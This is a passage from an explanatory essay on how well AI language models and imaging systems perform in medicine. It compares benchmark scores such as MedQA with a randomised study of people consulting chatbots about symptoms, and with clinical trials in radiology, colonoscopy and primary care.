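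The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine being the patient at home. Participants chose one of the five actions and named the conditions they had in mind. Three randomly assigned groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

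When the models received the full description and the questions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, that ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

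Records of the conversations show that information was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they worked from the full description, a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. The participants then often left the condition out of their own answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points.

Participants caused part of the first loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information. Seven of those 16 people supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A smaller part of the loss may come from the comparison, since the models working alone had instructions to name the conditions, while a participant might never have asked for them.

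The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

The second loss occurred when participants, who had no medical training, had to decide which of the models' suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. About 39% of the conditions that participants finally listed were correct, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

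Even working alone, the models were much better at naming a condition than at deciding what to do about it. For a patient with a brain bleed, deciding to call for help matters more than naming the condition. Of the three models, Llama 3 was the best at naming a relevant condition, which it did 99% of the time, but the worst at choosing the right action, which it did only 49% of the time. The marking for conditions was generous, because one correct name was enough no matter how many wrong ones came with it.

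Bean and colleagues also checked whether MedQA could have predicted these problems, using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but people using that model for the matching scenario succeeded less than 20% of the time. MedQA scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. That finding is less certain than the size of the gap, because there were only ten scenarios, one of which had just six matching questions.

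Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When GPT-4o played the patient, it chose the right action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. It did better than the real participants, and its results varied much less. A language model apparently describes symptoms to another language model more helpfully than most people do, so a developer who tests only with simulated patients will miss some of the difficulties people have.

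The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also had little at stake, since they were not really ill. But they were assigned to groups at random, so the results are good evidence that these models did not help people with these cases, though not that the models lacked medical knowledge. A doctor who knew the same facts would also have to find out what the patient had forgotten to mention and make sure the patient understood the advice, and MedQA tests neither skill.

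### Reading scans and being a radiologist

Radiology is the best-known case in which people mistook a task for a job. In 2016, Hinton advised that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* slightly paraphrases the forecast and includes his caveat that it might take ten years. Ten years have passed, and there is a shortage of radiologists.

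Hinton told Topol in 2023 that the prediction had been "daring and incorrect". He said he had meant only that AI would be better at interpreting scans, not that it would do everything a radiologist does. He thought AI was already comparable with radiologists on many kinds of scan. He expected it to give routine second opinions within ten years, and perhaps in 15 to be so good that the doctor's opinion would be the second one. He thought his original five-year forecast was wrong by a factor of about three, which would move it to 2031.

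That is a fair account of the forecast but not of the advice. A machine that reads scans better than radiologists is enough reason to stop training them only if reading scans is nearly the whole job. A commenter in the forum discussion points out that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, such as blocking off a blood vessel, which are much harder to automate.

Discussing the forecast with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell said it is "almost like a fallacy" to assume that a system can do a job because it can do a set of the job's tasks. AI researchers divide the world into tasks because they can test tasks. Mitchell calls this habit "the tyranny of tasks", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

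There can be a shortage of radiologists even if AI reads scans well. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and 40% on other work. If AI halves the reading time, the same work takes 70% of the time it used to. But if the number of patients then rises by half, hospitals need 5% more radiologists than before (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

Hinton's narrower claim has some support. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI working alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists did. The AI's skill was real, at least on those X-rays, but the radiologists did no better with its help than without it, much like the people who consulted a chatbot about their symptoms.

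### Trials with real patients

In his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, Topol described AI in medicine as "very short on real-world clinical proof". Several large trials have since provided some. In these trials, researchers randomly assign doctors or patients to work with or without AI, then compare the results. The patients are new, so the AI cannot have memorised their diagnoses, and their cases still contain the irrelevant details that a test writer would remove.

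Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, an essay in *Dædalus*, thinks AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far is better reading of medical images. The largest trial he describes included more than 100,000 women who had mammograms. Radiologists who used AI found about 30% more breast cancers than those who didn't, and 25% more invasive tumours. If radiologists alone found ten cancers in every 2,000 women screened, a 30% increase would mean three more.

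Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused any harm. The rise in invasive tumours makes it less likely that the AI was mainly picking up harmless ones. Measuring how much the women benefited would also require the number of false alarms and, years later, the number of deaths.

Topol also cites 40 randomised trials of AI that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks possible growths. Across the trials, detection of polyps and adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, rose by more than 20%. An unusual hospital or a very good team might account for the result of one trial, but is unlikely to explain a consistent benefit across 40 trials.

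These results are strong evidence for systems that do one visual task with a doctor in charge. We can infer little from them about whether a language model that passes the licensing exam can practise medicine. They also measure what the doctor and the AI achieved together, so they don't show how the AI would do alone.

Two other trials come closer to general medical care. One was run at medical centres on four continents, and Topol reports that AI improved both the diagnosis of seven major eye diseases and how doctors managed them. The other covered nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians who could consult an AI tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Fewer errors should improve patients' health, but counting errors does not measure health directly.

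The clinicians in Nairobi benefited from AI advice and Bean's participants did not, though both groups were free to ignore it. Training is a likely reason, because clinicians know which symptoms to report and can recognise a bad suggestion, whereas many of Bean's participants could do neither. In mammography, nobody has to describe symptoms to the AI because it receives the image directly. The studies also differed in their tools, patients and measures, so this comparison cannot confirm the explanation.

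Topol is more careful about experiments that replace patients with actors. In one, with 150 case scenarios, AI outperformed specialist doctors on 30 of 32 measures, but he notes that the setup does not represent ordinary medical practice. An actor has learned the case and has time to talk, and nobody's health depends on the outcome.

Despite his optimism, Topol writes that language models are not ready for broad medical use, partly because of their failures in stress tests. He is also concerned about patients who use them without a doctor, and says there are no objective data on whether this does more good or harm. Bean's experiment measured people's choices in invented cases, not effects on their health. According to a survey that Bean and colleagues cite, one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month.
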